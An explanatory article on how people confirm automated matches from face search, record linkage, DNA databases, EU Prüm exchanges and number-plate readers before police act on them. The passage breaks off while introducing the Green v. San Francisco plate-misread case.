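# Human confirmation of automated matches before action is taken

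## Exact matches, scored matches and what a person can check

Automated matching software compares an item, such as a face, a fingerprint, a number plate, a file or a name, with a database and reports which records correspond to it. Police forces, border agencies, benefit offices, online services and shops rely on it. A match is the software's report that two records correspond under the system's rule. A match can be wrong, and it can lead to an arrest or a stopped payment, so many organisations have a person, the reviewer, accept or reject it before anyone acts on it. Confirmation is the reviewer's acceptance of a match.

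### One search, from the photograph to the arrest

In a police face search, a detective may start with a still from a shop's camera and no name. Software finds the face in the still, aligns it and turns it into a template, a list of numbers that represents the face. It compares this template with the template of every photograph in a gallery, such as the force's past arrest photographs, and gives each comparison a similarity score. In *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother (2026) gives an example in which the eight highest scores run from 3.142 down to 0.016. The eight faces with those scores form a candidate list, and each is a candidate, a possible match that nobody has yet confirmed.

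The automated stage ends there. An examiner then compares each candidate's photograph with the still, checks the case file for details of age, build or whereabouts, and either picks one face or rejects all eight. If the examiner picks one, the name is released to the detective, who may then interview the person, look for other evidence or ask for an arrest warrant. A false candidate whose name is released may spend a night in a cell, while one rejected before then takes up a few minutes of an examiner's time and probably never hears of it.

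Saying that someone checked a match can mean three different things. The person may have checked whether the two items correspond, for example whether the face in the still is the face in the arrest photograph. They may have checked whether the stored record is correct and current, for example whether the name under the photograph belongs to that face and whether the warrant attached to the name is still in force. Or they may have checked whether the match justifies the action, for example whether the man's presence in the shop, if he has been correctly identified, gives grounds to arrest him.

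Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the other two. A camera can read a number plate correctly and find it on a list of stolen cars a week after the owner got the car back. The man in the still can be the man in the gallery, but also a customer who left before the theft. The questions also require different people to answer them. An examiner with two photographs can judge only whether they correspond. The issuing court knows whether a warrant still stands. Judging the arrest requires knowledge of the law and the rest of the case, especially whether there is corroboration, meaning evidence against the person that would stand without the match.

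Where a person's effort is best spent depends on how the software matches in the first place.

### Matching by a fixed rule

Deterministic matching requires chosen values, such as a plate number, a surname and date of birth, or a file hash (a short code computed from a file's contents), to be identical. It produces no score. Having a person reread two identical strings adds almost nothing, because the errors are in how the strings were produced and in what they refer to.

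The classic description of those errors comes from *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), by Fellegi and Sunter, two statisticians at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics. Any process that produces records introduces mistakes and gaps. Two different people can therefore have identical records, either through a mistake or because the records hold too few characteristics to tell them apart. One person can also have two records that differ.

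Name plus date of birth, for example, is too few characteristics to identify a person reliably. Suppose that 1,000 people in a national file share a first name and surname, and that their birth dates are spread evenly over 55 years, or about 20,000 days. Those 1,000 people form 499,500 pairs, and about 25 of the pairs will also share a birth date. An exact-match rule would accept all 25. Each person has only about a 5% chance of having such a double, so the coincidence seems too unlikely to worry about in any single case. Real files should contain somewhat more of these pairs, because first names go in and out of fashion and people who share one tend to be of similar age.

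Misread characters cause a different failure. If a camera's software reads a B as an 8, it can produce an exact match to another car's number. A reviewer can catch this error by checking the photograph of the plate rather than the text the software extracted from it. The photograph won't show that a record is out of date, as with the recovered car still on the stolen list, so somebody has to ask whoever keeps the list.

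Fixed rules also miss people. If a woman changes her surname, or a clerk swaps her day and month of birth, her two records don't agree and the rule finds no match. Loosening the rule to surname and year of birth, for example, would find the records with the swapped date, but it would also match many strangers.

### Matching by score

Faces, voices and fingerprints never repeat exactly. Two photographs of one person differ in light, angle and age, so a system that accepted only exact matches would find nobody. Probabilistic matching instead scores how similar two items are and counts them as a match when the score reaches a threshold. NIST defines a rate for each of the two errors this can produce. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score at or above the threshold, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two images of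 one person that score below it.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. In Grother's example, a threshold of 3.0 cuts a list of eight candidates to one and excludes the runner-up, which scored 2.998. Grother says the system's owner sets the threshold to implement a policy, but an operator can sometimes change it during a search. In his outline of the search tool from Clearview AI, a company that supplies face search to police, a threshold of 45 returns nobody, and an optional second pass at 42 returns two leads, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8. NIST also links the choice of threshold to the labour available for review, since a high threshold returns only strong hits and leaves people less to look at.

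A strict threshold can make a system miss many people who are in the database. In NIST results updated in May 2026, an iris-recognition algorithm searched 500,000 enrolled people. Using a single eye, it missed 1.2% of enrolled people when the threshold allowed a false match in one of every 100 searches for people who weren't enrolled. When the threshold allowed only one in 1,000, it missed 11.3%. With both eyes, misses rose only from 0.51% to 0.61%, so a better sample can reduce misses more than a better-placed threshold. Because the miss rate depends on the threshold, NIST's reports on searches with latent fingerprints, the marks that fingers leave on surfaces, describe any single performance number, such as a hit rate, as inadequate.

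The word "deterministic" can cause confusion here. Programmers call a program deterministic if the same input always produces the same output, and a face algorithm may well be deterministic in that sense, giving the same two photographs the same score every time. The match is still a judgement of likelihood, because even a repeatable score is only evidence about whether the photographs show the same person.

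Grother gives an example using two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 strongly match the pair, with scores that fewer than one in two million comparisons of different people would reach. An algorithm from 2014 gave the pair a score that 48% of such comparisons would reach, which is close to no evidence. Rerunning the algorithms would not show which is right, because each could return the same answer every time. The raw scores don't show it either, since the strong match from 2025 had a score of 0.4118, while another 2014 algorithm scored the pair at 0.562 and failed to match it. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) points out that scores cannot be compared across algorithms, so a reviewer who sees only "0.56" learns very little about whether the photographs match.

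Some matching falls between exact and scored. DNA laboratories compare profiles marker by marker, much as a fixed rule would, but the weight of a match depends on how rare the profile is. A fixed procedure computes a perceptual hash, which is a code based on how a picture looks, but systems count two hashes as a match even if they are only close.

### Two cut-offs, with a clerk in between

When matching records with names, dates and addresses, an office may require exact agreement or score the agreement. In 1969, Fellegi and Sunter worked out the best way to score it, including when a person should review the match.

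Scored matching compares two records field by field and notes the pattern of agreements and disagreements. If m is the probability of that pattern when the records belong to the same person, and u is its probability when they belong to different people, the ratio m/u measures how strongly the pattern favours a match. Fellegi and Sunter set two cut-offs on this ratio. A pair above the upper cut-off is a link, a pair below the lower one is a non-link, and a pair between them is what they call a possible link. *Record Linkage* (Lahiri and Law, 2015) describes the decision on a possible link as waiting for clerical review.

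If errors and coincidences in one field are independent of those in another, the ratio for the whole pair is the product of the ratios for the fields. (In practice one adds their logarithms, which is equivalent.) Suppose an office holds two files on the same 100,000 people and finds two records with the same surname and date of birth but different postcodes. The probabilities in this example are invented but plausible.

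| Field | Result | m | u | m/u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | agrees | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 |
| Date of birth | agrees | 0.98 | 0.00005 | 19,600 |
| Postcode | differs | 0.20 | 0.999 | 0.2 |

Suppose two records share a surname and birth date but have different postcodes. Two records of the same person show the same surname 95% of the time, with misspellings and marriages accounting for the rest, while one stranger in 100 has this surname. Strangers share a birth date one time in 20,000. Postcodes differ in a fifth of true pairs, because people move house, and in nearly all false ones. Dividing the rate for true pairs by the rate for false pairs on each field, then multiplying the results, gives a score of about 370,000. If the office has set its cut-offs at 10,000 and 10 million, the score falls between them and the pair goes to a clerk.

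Two files of 100,000 records form 10 billion pairs, and only 100,000 of those pairs join a person to himself or herself, so the odds against any pair are about 100,000 to 1 before anyone compares the fields. Combined with the ratio of 370,000 to 1, those odds make this pair 3.7 times as likely to be one person as two. Roughly one such pair in five would be a mistake, so it is reasonable to ask a clerk to check. If the postcodes had agreed, with an m of 0.8 and a u of 0.001, the ratio would have been about 1.5 billion and the office would have linked the records without a clerk. A surname 100 times rarer would also have put the original pair above the upper cut-off. Fellegi and Sunter's weights work this way too, with agreement on a rarer name counting for more and a missing name counting neither for nor against a match.

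For any error levels that an office fixes in advance, their rule leaves the smallest possible share of pairs undecided. They wanted that share small because manual work is expensive, and they considered a process that leaves much of it "of doubtful utility". They also describe how to do without the clerk, by tolerating error levels high enough that the two cut-offs meet. An office that removes people from such a system and changes nothing else has therefore chosen to make more errors, whether or not anyone there saw it that way.

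The weak point is the assumption that the fields are independent. Twins share a surname, a birth date and, as children, a postcode, so in the example above two twins score 1.5 billion and are recorded as one person. Twins, triplets and other multiple births made up 3.2% of US live births in 2022, according to Grother's figures. Face algorithms have the same trouble, since identical twins score much as one person would. Adding a first-name field would separate most twins. But clerks would still review only the middle zone, which collects pairs with mixed evidence, so a pair that is wrong for a reason outside the model can score above the upper cut-off without any clerk seeing it.

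Clerks would not necessarily do better on their own, either. Eustat's *Record Linkage*, course material from the Basque statistics office, gives figures for an operation that moved much of its matching from clerks to computers. When 3,000 clerks did all the matching, the work took six months and had a false match rate of 5%. In 1988 computers made 70% of the matches, 600 clerks handled the rest in six weeks, and the rate was 0.5%. By 1990 there were 200 clerks and the rate was 0.2%. Other things may have improved over those years, but the figures don't seem to support sending every case to people.

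### Why a bigger database means more false matches

Searching a database involves many comparisons, as the postcode example did with its 10 billion pairs. A false match rate of one in a million is low enough for unlocking a phone, where the software makes one comparison, but a search makes one for each person in the database. At that rate, searching 10 million faces for someone who isn't there produces about 10 false matches on average.

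NIST gives the general formula. Write FMR for the false match rate of a single comparison, N for the number of people in the database, and FPIR (false positive identification rate) for the probability that a search for an absent person returns anyone at all:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

A search returns no match only if all N comparisons stay below the threshold, which is why the formula raises to the power of N. When N × FMR is far below 1, FPIR is very nearly N × FMR, so a list ten times as long makes a false match about ten times as likely. Grother gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and a false match rate of one in a million. Each honest visitor has a one in 2,000 chance of matching somebody on the list, so 10,000 visitors a day would produce about five false matches. With 10 million faces on the list and the same false match rate, FPIR is above 99.99%. Reducing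 it to three searches in 1,000 would require a threshold high enough to lower the false match rate to three in 10 billion.

According to NIST, a significant minority of algorithms don't follow the formula, and for some of these FPIR stays roughly constant as the database grows. Running the searches is the only way to know how a given algorithm behaves. NIST also observes that larger databases tend to produce higher scores because they hold more people who look alike. The strangers a reviewer sees from a very large database are therefore its most convincing lookalikes, and they are harder to reject than a stranger picked at random.

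False match rates also differ between groups of people. Grother shows that, at a single fixed threshold, a 2023 algorithm from Innovatrics falsely matched one in 16,000 comparisons between different Polish men aged 20 to 35, and one in 72 between different Nigerian women over 65. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* tracks such differences by age, sex and race for the algorithms it tests, and they vary a good deal from one algorithm to another.

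The difference in false matches between groups also depends on the make-up of the database. In an example from Grother, a gallery holds 20,000 people from a group with a false match rate of one in 100,000 and 80,000 from a group with a rate of one in 10 million, and false matches occur only within groups. Searching for 1,000 people from each group who are not in the gallery would produce about 200 false matches in the smaller group and eight in the larger. The overall rate would be about 10% of searches, but the rate would be 20% for the smaller group and 0.8% for the larger.

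### Current accuracy in face search

NIST runs the main public test of one-to-many face search, using algorithms that companies submit. The Japanese company NEC had the best result in the early 2024 round for arrest photographs searched against a gallery of 12 million people, where it scored 99.88% (SEN.news, *NEC Aces NIST 1:N Test For Facial Recognition Solutions*). The test held false positives to three in every 1,000 searches (SEN.news; Biometric Update, *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*). By July that year, NEC's algorithm missed 0.15% at the stricter setting of one false positive in 1,000 searches (ID Tech, *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art*, 2024). In August 2026 the French vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had placed first in the latest round, again on 12 million people, and had cut its errors on visa and border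 photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, but it gave no error rates.

These algorithms are very good. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery with 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms in 2026. Searching with a 2014 photograph of him in full profile returned the portrait in first place with a high score.

Even so, the share of matches that are correct depends on how many of the people searched are in the database. Suppose a border agency runs a million searches and one traveller in 1,000 is in the database. At the early 2024 rates, the system finds 99.88% of the travellers who are in the database, or about 999 of 1,000. It also returns a false match for 2,997 of the 999,000 who are not, so three in four of its matches are wrong.

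The test photographs are also better than those in most casework. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes its low error rates to mostly excellent pictures of cooperative subjects. In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018), the best algorithms had error rates below 0.2% on good portraits, but at least 10% of images needed human adjudication. Algorithms have improved since then. Very small or blurred faces remain a problem, and according to Grother they can raise the scores of strangers, which is worse than failing to find the right person. An old record can also make the comparison itself less accurate, in addition to carrying outdated information. With a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI and a gallery of 1.6 million, searches missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored picture was taken ten years earlier, in their early teens.

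Many investigators use no threshold. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reports that an algorithm from the company Keyless ranked the right person first in 99.93% of searches that used low-quality webcam images to search 1.6 million arrest photographs. The figure covers only searches for people who were in the gallery. Without a threshold, every search returns a candidate, so the algorithm's false alarm rate for people who aren't in the gallery is 100%, as Grother notes. Only the reviewer can conclude that the person is absent, and reviewers sometimes pick a wrong face.

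*Are you In or Out (of gallery)? Wisdom from the Same-Identity Crowd* (2025) describes a classifier that predicts whether the person in a search image is in the gallery at all. It worked with four face matchers on two datasets, including on search images degraded by blur, low resolution or sunglasses, and its accuracy was similar across demographic groups. Its predictions could help reviewers decide which candidate lists to treat with the most suspicion, though they will sometimes be wrong.

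## DNA matches and the release of a name

DNA databases separate the match from the name more than police face searches do. When a crime scene profile matches a convicted offender's in the US, or a record in another European country, the laboratory that ran the search normally gets a reference number and the matching profile. The laboratory learns whose profile it is only after people have confirmed the match.

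A DNA profile is a short list of numbers. At certain places in the DNA, called loci, a short sequence repeats, and the number of repeats varies from person to person. The laboratory records two counts at each locus, one inherited from each parent, and software compares the counts at every locus that two profiles have in common. Agreement at many loci is very strong evidence that the two samples came from one person, but agreement at only six can be a coincidence.

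### From candidate match to name in New York

CODIS, the Combined DNA Index System, connects local, state and national DNA indexes in the US. *Verifying and Reporting DNA Matches* (2026), a manual from New York City's medical examiner (NYC OCME), sets out the rules for the city's laboratory. Suppose DNA from an unsolved burglary in the city matches an offender in the state's databank.

The laboratory's CODIS staff print the day's matches with a detail report for each, and one of them compares the two profiles. A difference at one locus doesn't rule out a match, because two profiles from the same person can differ there. An analyst who can't decide must ask a supervisor. The reviewer also reads the case file to check whether the crime-scene profile belonged in the index. If the profile came from the victim, the homeowner or anyone else with a legitimate reason to be at the scene, staff should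 remove it from the index. Staff complete a checklist for every true match, and the laboratory aims to resolve each candidate match within 30 business days.

Up to this point, nobody in the laboratory knows the offender's name. Staff send a confirmation form to the state's criminal justice agency and to the databank, whose coordinator confirms the offender's sample. The agency then releases the name in a letter, along with the offender's state identification number and current location, if known. If the offender is in another state's database, that state's laboratory confirms the sample under its own procedure and sends the name.

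An analyst enters the hit in a web application, and a different person, either a supervisory analyst or a member of the CODIS staff, must approve it before an email goes to the police and the district attorney. This second reviewer has to check every field because, if a case contains several DNA profiles, the application may fill in the details of the wrong one. This error could attach the right name to the wrong piece of evidence even if everyone compared the profiles correctly.

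NYC OCME also recommends that investigators obtain a fresh sample from the offender before trial. The district attorney generally uses the match letter to get a court order for it. Testing the fresh sample shows whether the accused is the person whose DNA is in the databank, which comparing stored profiles can't establish. But the laboratory doesn't generally consider a fresh sample necessary for a grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring charges, so a person can be charged before anyone has done this check.

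Procedures for confirming an offender's stored sample vary by state. Under the Maine Forensic Biology Section's *CODIS Match Confirmation* (2026), staff take a new sample from the card that holds the offender's DNA and profile it again. They can skip this if they already hold two samples from the same person with the same profile. They also check that Maine law allowed the state to take DNA for that conviction. Retesting can catch a typing error or a mix-up in the laboratory that comparing two printed profiles would not reveal.

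Maine allows an exception when an urgent public safety concern requires an immediate response. The laboratory can then release the person's identity to authorised people before it has confirmed the offender's profile. This clearly makes sense in some cases, such as when a rapist seems likely to attack again within days, but it also gives police an unconfirmed name when they are likely to act on it fastest. The procedure doesn't define urgency or name the official who decides, and it has no step for withdrawing a name if the retest fails.

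### True matches with a false meaning

Two DNA profiles can come from the same person and the match can still mislead, if the DNA got onto the evidence through handling rather than through the crime. *Toward a European standard for elimination DNA databases* recounts the best-known case, the "Phantom of Heilbronn". Laboratories found the same woman's DNA in samples from more than 40 crime scenes in Germany, Austria and France, including the scene of a homicide. There was no serial offender, because the DNA had got onto the collection swabs during manufacture.

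In each of those cases, the DNA profiles did match. A stricter threshold would have kept every match, and a second analyst would have confirmed it. Laboratories can now detect tiny quantities of DNA, so they are more likely to pick up traces left by their own staff, police officers or anyone else who touches an exhibit.

New York's reviewers therefore check the paperwork for signs of contamination before any notice of a hit goes out. They read the evidence submission forms and the examination and testing records for both samples to see whether the same officer collected both items, whether the same analyst handled them and whether the laboratory processed them together. They also compare the precincts, the incidents and the descriptions of the attacker for inconsistencies. If one examiner handled both samples, or the laboratory examined them within the same week, the analyst must discuss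 the hit with a supervisor and a manager and record the discussion. The laboratory may then do further testing.

This probably would not have caught the phantom quickly. Swabs contaminated at a factory would link cases with different collectors, analysts and dates, so the only warning would be the oddness of the crimes themselves. Another defence is an elimination database, which holds the DNA profiles of laboratory staff, crime-scene officers and others who handle evidence, so that software can compare each new crime-scene profile with theirs. These databases can detect contamination only from people who are in them, so they would have had to include the swab factory's workers. European countries still differ in whom they include.

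Innocent contact raises a similar problem. In a sexual assault case, the DNA may belong to a consensual partner, so New York's analysts must ask for a sample from that partner, where appropriate, before they report a match. Sometimes they can't even get the partner's name. They then send police the offender's name and ask to be told if the offender and the partner are the same man. The laboratory can't find this out without releasing the name, so a rule that required every doubt to be settled before release would prevent some doubts from being settled.

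### Six matching loci and millions of profiles

Coincidental matches are a bigger problem in Europe, where countries compare whole databases with one another. In 2005 seven countries signed a treaty in Prüm, Germany, to let one another search their DNA, fingerprint and vehicle databases, and the EU turned much of it into law in 2008. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2008/616/JHA* (2008), software reports a hit when two DNA profiles agree fully at six or more loci. It also reports near matches, in which one further value differs, because a typing or laboratory error could explain the difference. The reply contains an identification number but no personal information. Under the 2008 system, countries obtain the name later, through their legal assistance procedures.

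Toom (2018), in *Cross-Border Exchange and Comparison of Forensic DNA Data*, a study for the European Parliament, describes an earlier trial outside the treaty. Dutch authorities posted a disk with 2,159 profiles from unsolved crimes to Britain, where it took a year to reach the right desk. In January 2008 the British compared the profiles with the almost four million in their own database and found 45 potential matches. Further testing confirmed five of them.

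Those 40 false matches came from about 8.6 billion comparisons, a false match rate of roughly one in 200 million. If police already had one suspect and tested only him, a match with that error rate would be powerful evidence. The trial produced eight false matches for every real one because, as with large face databases, it involved so many comparisons.

More loci would cure most of this. Suppose that two strangers agree at a typical locus one time in 15, an invented but plausible figure, and that the loci vary independently. They would then agree at seven loci once in about 170 million comparisons and at 12 loci once in about 130 trillion. By 2016, Toom reports, the Prüm countries had 1.139 million crime-scene profiles and 6.12 million profiles of known people available for comparison, which makes about seven trillion pairs. Comparing them all would produce some 41,000 chance matches at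 seven loci, and probably none at 12. (Close relatives share much more of their DNA than strangers, so the true figures would be worse.)

European laboratories recognised the problem early. The standard European set had seven loci, and Promega's *Expansion of the European Standard Set* explains that these would not be enough once mass exchanges began, particularly since many stored profiles are only partial. Two networks of forensic laboratories discussed a larger set in 2005, and five loci were later added. Old profiles lack the new loci unless someone has tested the sample again. According to *A Fast-Fourier-Transform-Based Dynamic Likelihood Ratio Framework for Controlling False Positives*, countries that started their databases in the 1990s, including the Netherlands and the UK, still hold profiles with only six loci.

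Van der Beek (2011), the custodian of the Dutch database, describes in *Forensic DNA Profiles Crossing Borders in Europe* a stain that matched two different Germans at six loci. Further testing excluded both. Germany held more than 600,000 profiles of known people with eight loci, but Dutch laboratories didn't normally test one of the eight, so most Dutch and German profiles could be compared at only seven. A match should therefore be judged by the number of loci the two profiles share, which can be smaller than the number in either profile.

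Near matches were less reliable. By July 2011 the Dutch exchange had produced 10,138 matches of all kinds, and 3,676 of them, over a third, agreed at six loci and had one mismatch. Van der Beek attributes these to chance. His laboratory ignored them unless a stain from a serious crime matched a person abroad and the mismatch might have come from a value that the test had failed to detect. It found one real match among the 3,676 this way, though there may have been others, since it left most of them untested. Near matches at nine or ten loci were much rarer, and some of those were real. Allowing one mismatch produces far more false matches when few loci agree than when many do.

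The share of false matches therefore depends on which matches one counts. It was 89% in the trial with Britain. In an interview quoted by Toom, another database custodian told the researchers Machado and Granja that a match at six markers has a more than 60% chance of being false. This custodian doesn't report six-marker matches, because a magistrate can't tell a good match from a bad one.

Comparing the profiles again would not have helped, because two profiles that agree by coincidence will still agree. The 2008 decision already required the national contact point, the office that handles these exchanges, to compare the two profiles and check the value of the evidence before legal assistance began. To expose the coincidence, a laboratory has to test more loci, which takes money and enough remaining sample, or at least calculate how rare the shared profile is. NYC OCME requires such a calculation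 when crime-scene DNA matches a suspect whose profile it already holds. The calculation gives a likelihood ratio, the same m/u that clerks use to link records, and the laboratory reports a hit only if the ratio clearly favours a match.

Toom found that some jurisdictions requested or handed over personal information based on six- and seven-locus matches without thorough follow-up, and that police had arrested people who were under suspicion until they were proven innocent. For *Risks and benefits of transnational exchange of forensic DNA data*, Machado and Granja (2019) interviewed 47 officials who run transnational DNA data exchanges in 22 countries. The officials named prosecution based on a false match as one of the risks.

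The obvious remedy is a higher threshold. The UK government's *Prum Feasibility Project* recommended comparing only crime-scene profiles with at least eight loci, and repeating the analysis of eight- and nine-locus matches before any court proceedings if enough sample remained. The US national index has accepted profiles with eight of its original core loci since 2016, if the expected rarity of a match is at least one in ten million. Even so, searching ten million people with a profile at that limit would turn up about one stranger on average.

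Other Prüm countries resisted a higher minimum because they would lose real matches. The size of that loss is hard to judge, since few countries publish the outcomes of their matches. Taverne and Broeders, whose work Toom summarises, followed the 2,020 Dutch matches of 2010. Of these, 568 linked a Dutch crime scene to a person in a foreign database. Dutch prosecutors requested legal assistance on 138 and passed 86 on to the police, and 37 contributed to a prosecution. Most of this attrition can't be attributed to false matches, because prosecutors also dropped cases that were old, minor or legally awkward. But the figures suggest that a country could drop many of its weakest matches without losing many prosecutions.

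### Names within 48 hours

The European Union's *Prüm II Regulation* (2024), formally Regulation 2024/982, is meant to replace most of the 2008 rules. It adds face images and, for countries that choose to take part, police records. A central router will carry the biometric searches, replacing the separate connections between each pair of countries. The regulation also sets a deadline for releasing names.

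Suppose police in Vienna search with a fingerprint from a crime scene. The router passes it to the other countries' databases, which automatically return any matching prints with their reference numbers but without names. If the Austrian contact point decides to confirm a match, at least one qualified member of staff must review it manually. (Some other EU rules on biometric matches require two people.) Austria must also describe the facts and the offence, so that the country holding the record can judge whether the request is proportionate. That country then has 48 hours to return the core data, which include the person's names, date of birth, nationality and the offence for which police took the prints. It can take longer if its national law requires a judge's permission.

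Recital 29, in the explanatory preamble, lists four decisions that people should make: launching the query, confirming the match, requesting the core data and releasing them. The binding articles require the manual review for confirming a match, and they require a human to decide whether to release the core data.

The first of these decisions is a weak safeguard for DNA. When a country connects to the router, it compares all its DNA profiles with those of every other country, and it later does the same with each new profile. The searches must take place within individual cases, but one decision to start a comparison can cover an enormous number of pairs. Confirmation is also less demanding than in the US. The country that holds a DNA record may confirm the match too, but it doesn't have to. The matching procedure doesn't require it to retest the stored sample as Maine does, or require the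 reviewer to test more loci. The Commission, the EU's executive, is to set the minimum number of loci in separate rules, and that number may do more to prevent false matches than the manual review.

The same law treats other searches differently:

| Search with | What comes back automatically | What people must do before further details follow |
|---|---|---|
| DNA, a fingerprint or a face | Matching biometric data and a reference number | A qualified person confirms the match, and the country holding the record decides on release |
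| At least two of first name, surname and date of birth, in the police-record index | Reference numbers and an indication of match quality | The searching country sends a reasoned request, and the other country decides whether to share |
| A complete number plate or chassis number | Data on the vehicle and its owner or holder | Nothing |

A plate search therefore gives police a person's details with no manual confirmation, even though the law's preamble states that nobody's core data will be exchanged automatically. This is consistent only because "core data" refers to what follows a biometric match. One good reason for the difference is that rechecking an exact match adds almost nothing. Another is volume. In 2011, according to Toom's figures, the Prüm countries made 260,253 vehicle requests that returned information, compared with 20,719 DNA matches and 2,553 verified fingerprint matches.

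However, even an exact match can point to the wrong person. The owner may have sold the car last week, or may have been at home while someone else drove it, and nobody has to consider either possibility before one country sends the details to the other. The law also allows police to do the reverse and search for the vehicles of a suspect or convicted person, if the other country's law permits it. They must enter the person's first name, surname and date of birth. These details don't always identify one person, as the earlier example of 1,000 people with one name showed, but the vehicle articles don't require confirmation here either. By contrast, when police search the police-record index with the same details, people on both sides have to make a decision before anything more is shared.

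Under the Regulation, countries can use the router only after the Commission has adopted the technical rules and eu-LISA, the agency that builds the EU's large police and border databases, has declared a comprehensive test successful. The Commission then sets the date from which countries can use it. They must use it from a year after that date, or two years after if the Commission grants a postponement. Face images follow two years after the start. Until the start date, the 2008 rules on DNA continue to apply, including the minimum of six loci.

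### What campaigners wanted and what they got

In *Respecting fundamental rights in the cross-border investigation of serious crimes* (2022), EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, called the human review in the Commission's draft law "meaningless window-dressing". The draft allowed 24 hours for the release of core data and gave the country holding the record no formal opportunity to object. Under the old system, that country could refuse, for example if it doubted that the search was necessary or feared for the person's rights. The draft's preamble mentioned "a certain degree of human intervention", but its articles contained no equivalent.

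Parliament and the member states' governments changed this part. The final law has the 48-hour limit, a description of the offence so that the holder can assess proportionality, and the binding requirement that a human decide on release. It is less clear how far this gives the holder a right to refuse. Under the article on core data, the data "shall be returned" once the conditions are met, while a later article on searches by Europol, the EU's police agency, lets countries decide "whether to return" them. The better reading is probably that member states can refuse a disproportionate request, because the preamble gives them control over release and a human decision would be pointless if the answer had to be yes.

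EDRi also objected that biometric data cross the border before anybody has checked the match. At most one person on a face search's candidate list is the right one. EDRi wanted someone in the country that holds the data to check the result before sending it, in addition to the reviewer in the country that receives it. The legislators kept the automatic reply. This is practical, since a reviewer can't compare two faces without seeing both, and a check at each end would double the work. But it also sends a foreign police force the faces or prints of people on the list who had nothing to do with the crime.

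EDRi's point about who reviews matches is harder to answer, because the country that confirms a match is the one that wants to solve the case. EDRi asked for independent reviewers and for minimum standards on their number and qualifications. The final text requires one qualified person but does not require that person to be independent. That may be enough for a good fingerprint. It is a weaker safeguard for faces, which people often misjudge, and it does not protect against a coincidental DNA match at six loci.

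EDRi's simplest and perhaps most useful proposal was to require police to have corroborating evidence before they arrested or detained anyone on a Prüm match. The articles on matching and core data contain no such condition. An honest reviewer can confirm a match between two profiles that agree by chance, the other country can release the name within two days, and police can then arrest a person against whom they have no other evidence. Requiring other evidence would have protected the people in Toom's study whom police arrested because of a chance match, even where the laboratory had no sample left to test.

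## Number-plate and warrant hits at the roadside

Police act much faster on a number plate than on a DNA profile. A camera reads a passing car's plate, software finds the same number on a list of stolen vehicles, and a few minutes later officers may be pointing guns at the driver. The numbers match exactly, but the car may not be stolen, and an officer at the roadside can see only some of the possible reasons.

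### From a photograph to an alert

A plate reader is a camera on a pole, a trailer or a police car, with software attached. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2024), an algorithm finds the plate in the picture, reads its characters and compares them with a hot list of plates on vehicles that police want to find. If the plate is listed, the system can alert an officer at once. US forces most often build their hot lists from the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), the FBI's index of wanted people, missing people and stolen property. The FBI sends out new plate data twice a day.

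An alert can be wrong in three main ways. The software may misread a character, so that the car's real number isn't on the list. It may read the number correctly, but the listed plate may belong to another vehicle, such as a motorcycle from a different state. Or the number and the vehicle may both be right, but the record may be out of date.

NCIC's "exact" matches can still confuse one vehicle with another. Under NCIC's *Vehicle File* (2026), a chapter of the system's operating manual, an officer's query can leave out the state that issued the plate, and the system uses only the number to search its records of vehicles used in felonies. It ignores hyphens, so plate 1-1568 matches plate 11-568. Where this could cause a false match, the agency entering the record must put the hyphenated number in a notes field for people to read.

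NCIC also changes every letter O to a zero. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) lists wrongful stops, including one in Morristown, Tennessee. The institute is a legal group that represents residents suing two cities over their cameras. In June 2024, Morristown officers held two grandparents at gunpoint in front of their three-year-old granddaughter after a camera read an O as a zero. An officer who typed the correct number into NCIC could have got the same hit, the system's word for a match.

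### Asking the agency that entered the record

Before officers arrest someone or seize a car on an NCIC hit, they must confirm the hit with the agency that entered the record. Under NCIC's *Introduction* (2026), the officers' agency must make sure that the person or vehicle is the one in the record, check that the warrant or theft report is still outstanding, and find out what the other agency wants done. For example, the agency that holds a valid warrant may not be willing to collect the person from another state.

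The other agency must reply within ten minutes if the request is urgent, and within an hour if it is routine. A request is urgent if the hit is the only reason for detaining the suspect. It is usually routine if police already hold him on local charges. Agencies should send these requests through Nlets, a message network for police, and Nlets' *General Information* gives the same deadlines. Someone must be available to answer at any hour.

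The deadline doesn't guarantee an answer, since the other agency may reply only that it needs a stated amount of extra time. If it doesn't reply, the officer's agency sends a second request, with copies to the officials who oversee NCIC use on each side. The official responsible for the agency that didn't reply must then cancel the record. This seems a good rule, because people shouldn't keep being arrested on a record that nobody will confirm.

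However, officers can stop the car before the match is confirmed. NCIC's list of actions that require confirmation includes arrests and seizures but not traffic stops, although the list isn't meant to be complete. A driver may therefore spend the ten-minute wait for confirmation in handcuffs. Police have a practical reason to stop the car first, since a real thief driving at 30 miles an hour could be five miles away after ten minutes.

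Warrant hits need confirmation even more than plate hits, because NCIC matches names loosely. A standard search requires the exact date of birth, but it compares surnames by sound. For common surnames, it also compares the first letter of the first name. A search for James Smith can therefore return a warrant for John Smith if the two men have the same date of birth. The officer can see that the first names differ, but may need to ask the agency with the case file whether the wanted man also calls himself James.

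Even a confirmed hit doesn't always justify an arrest. The driver of a car stolen an hour ago is probably the thief, but if the theft was two years ago, the driver may well have bought the car innocently, and NCIC requires additional facts before an arrest. Hits in some files, such as those on gang members and registered sex offenders, need no confirmation because the files exist to warn officers about a person. An error in one of these files could still change how an officer approaches a car.

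### The stop of Denise Green

*Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, shows how a check can be missed when several officers share the work. On the night of 30 March 2009, Denise Green, a 47-year-old with no criminal record, drove her burgundy Lexus past a police car with a plate reader. The software misread her plate, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750, which was on the list.

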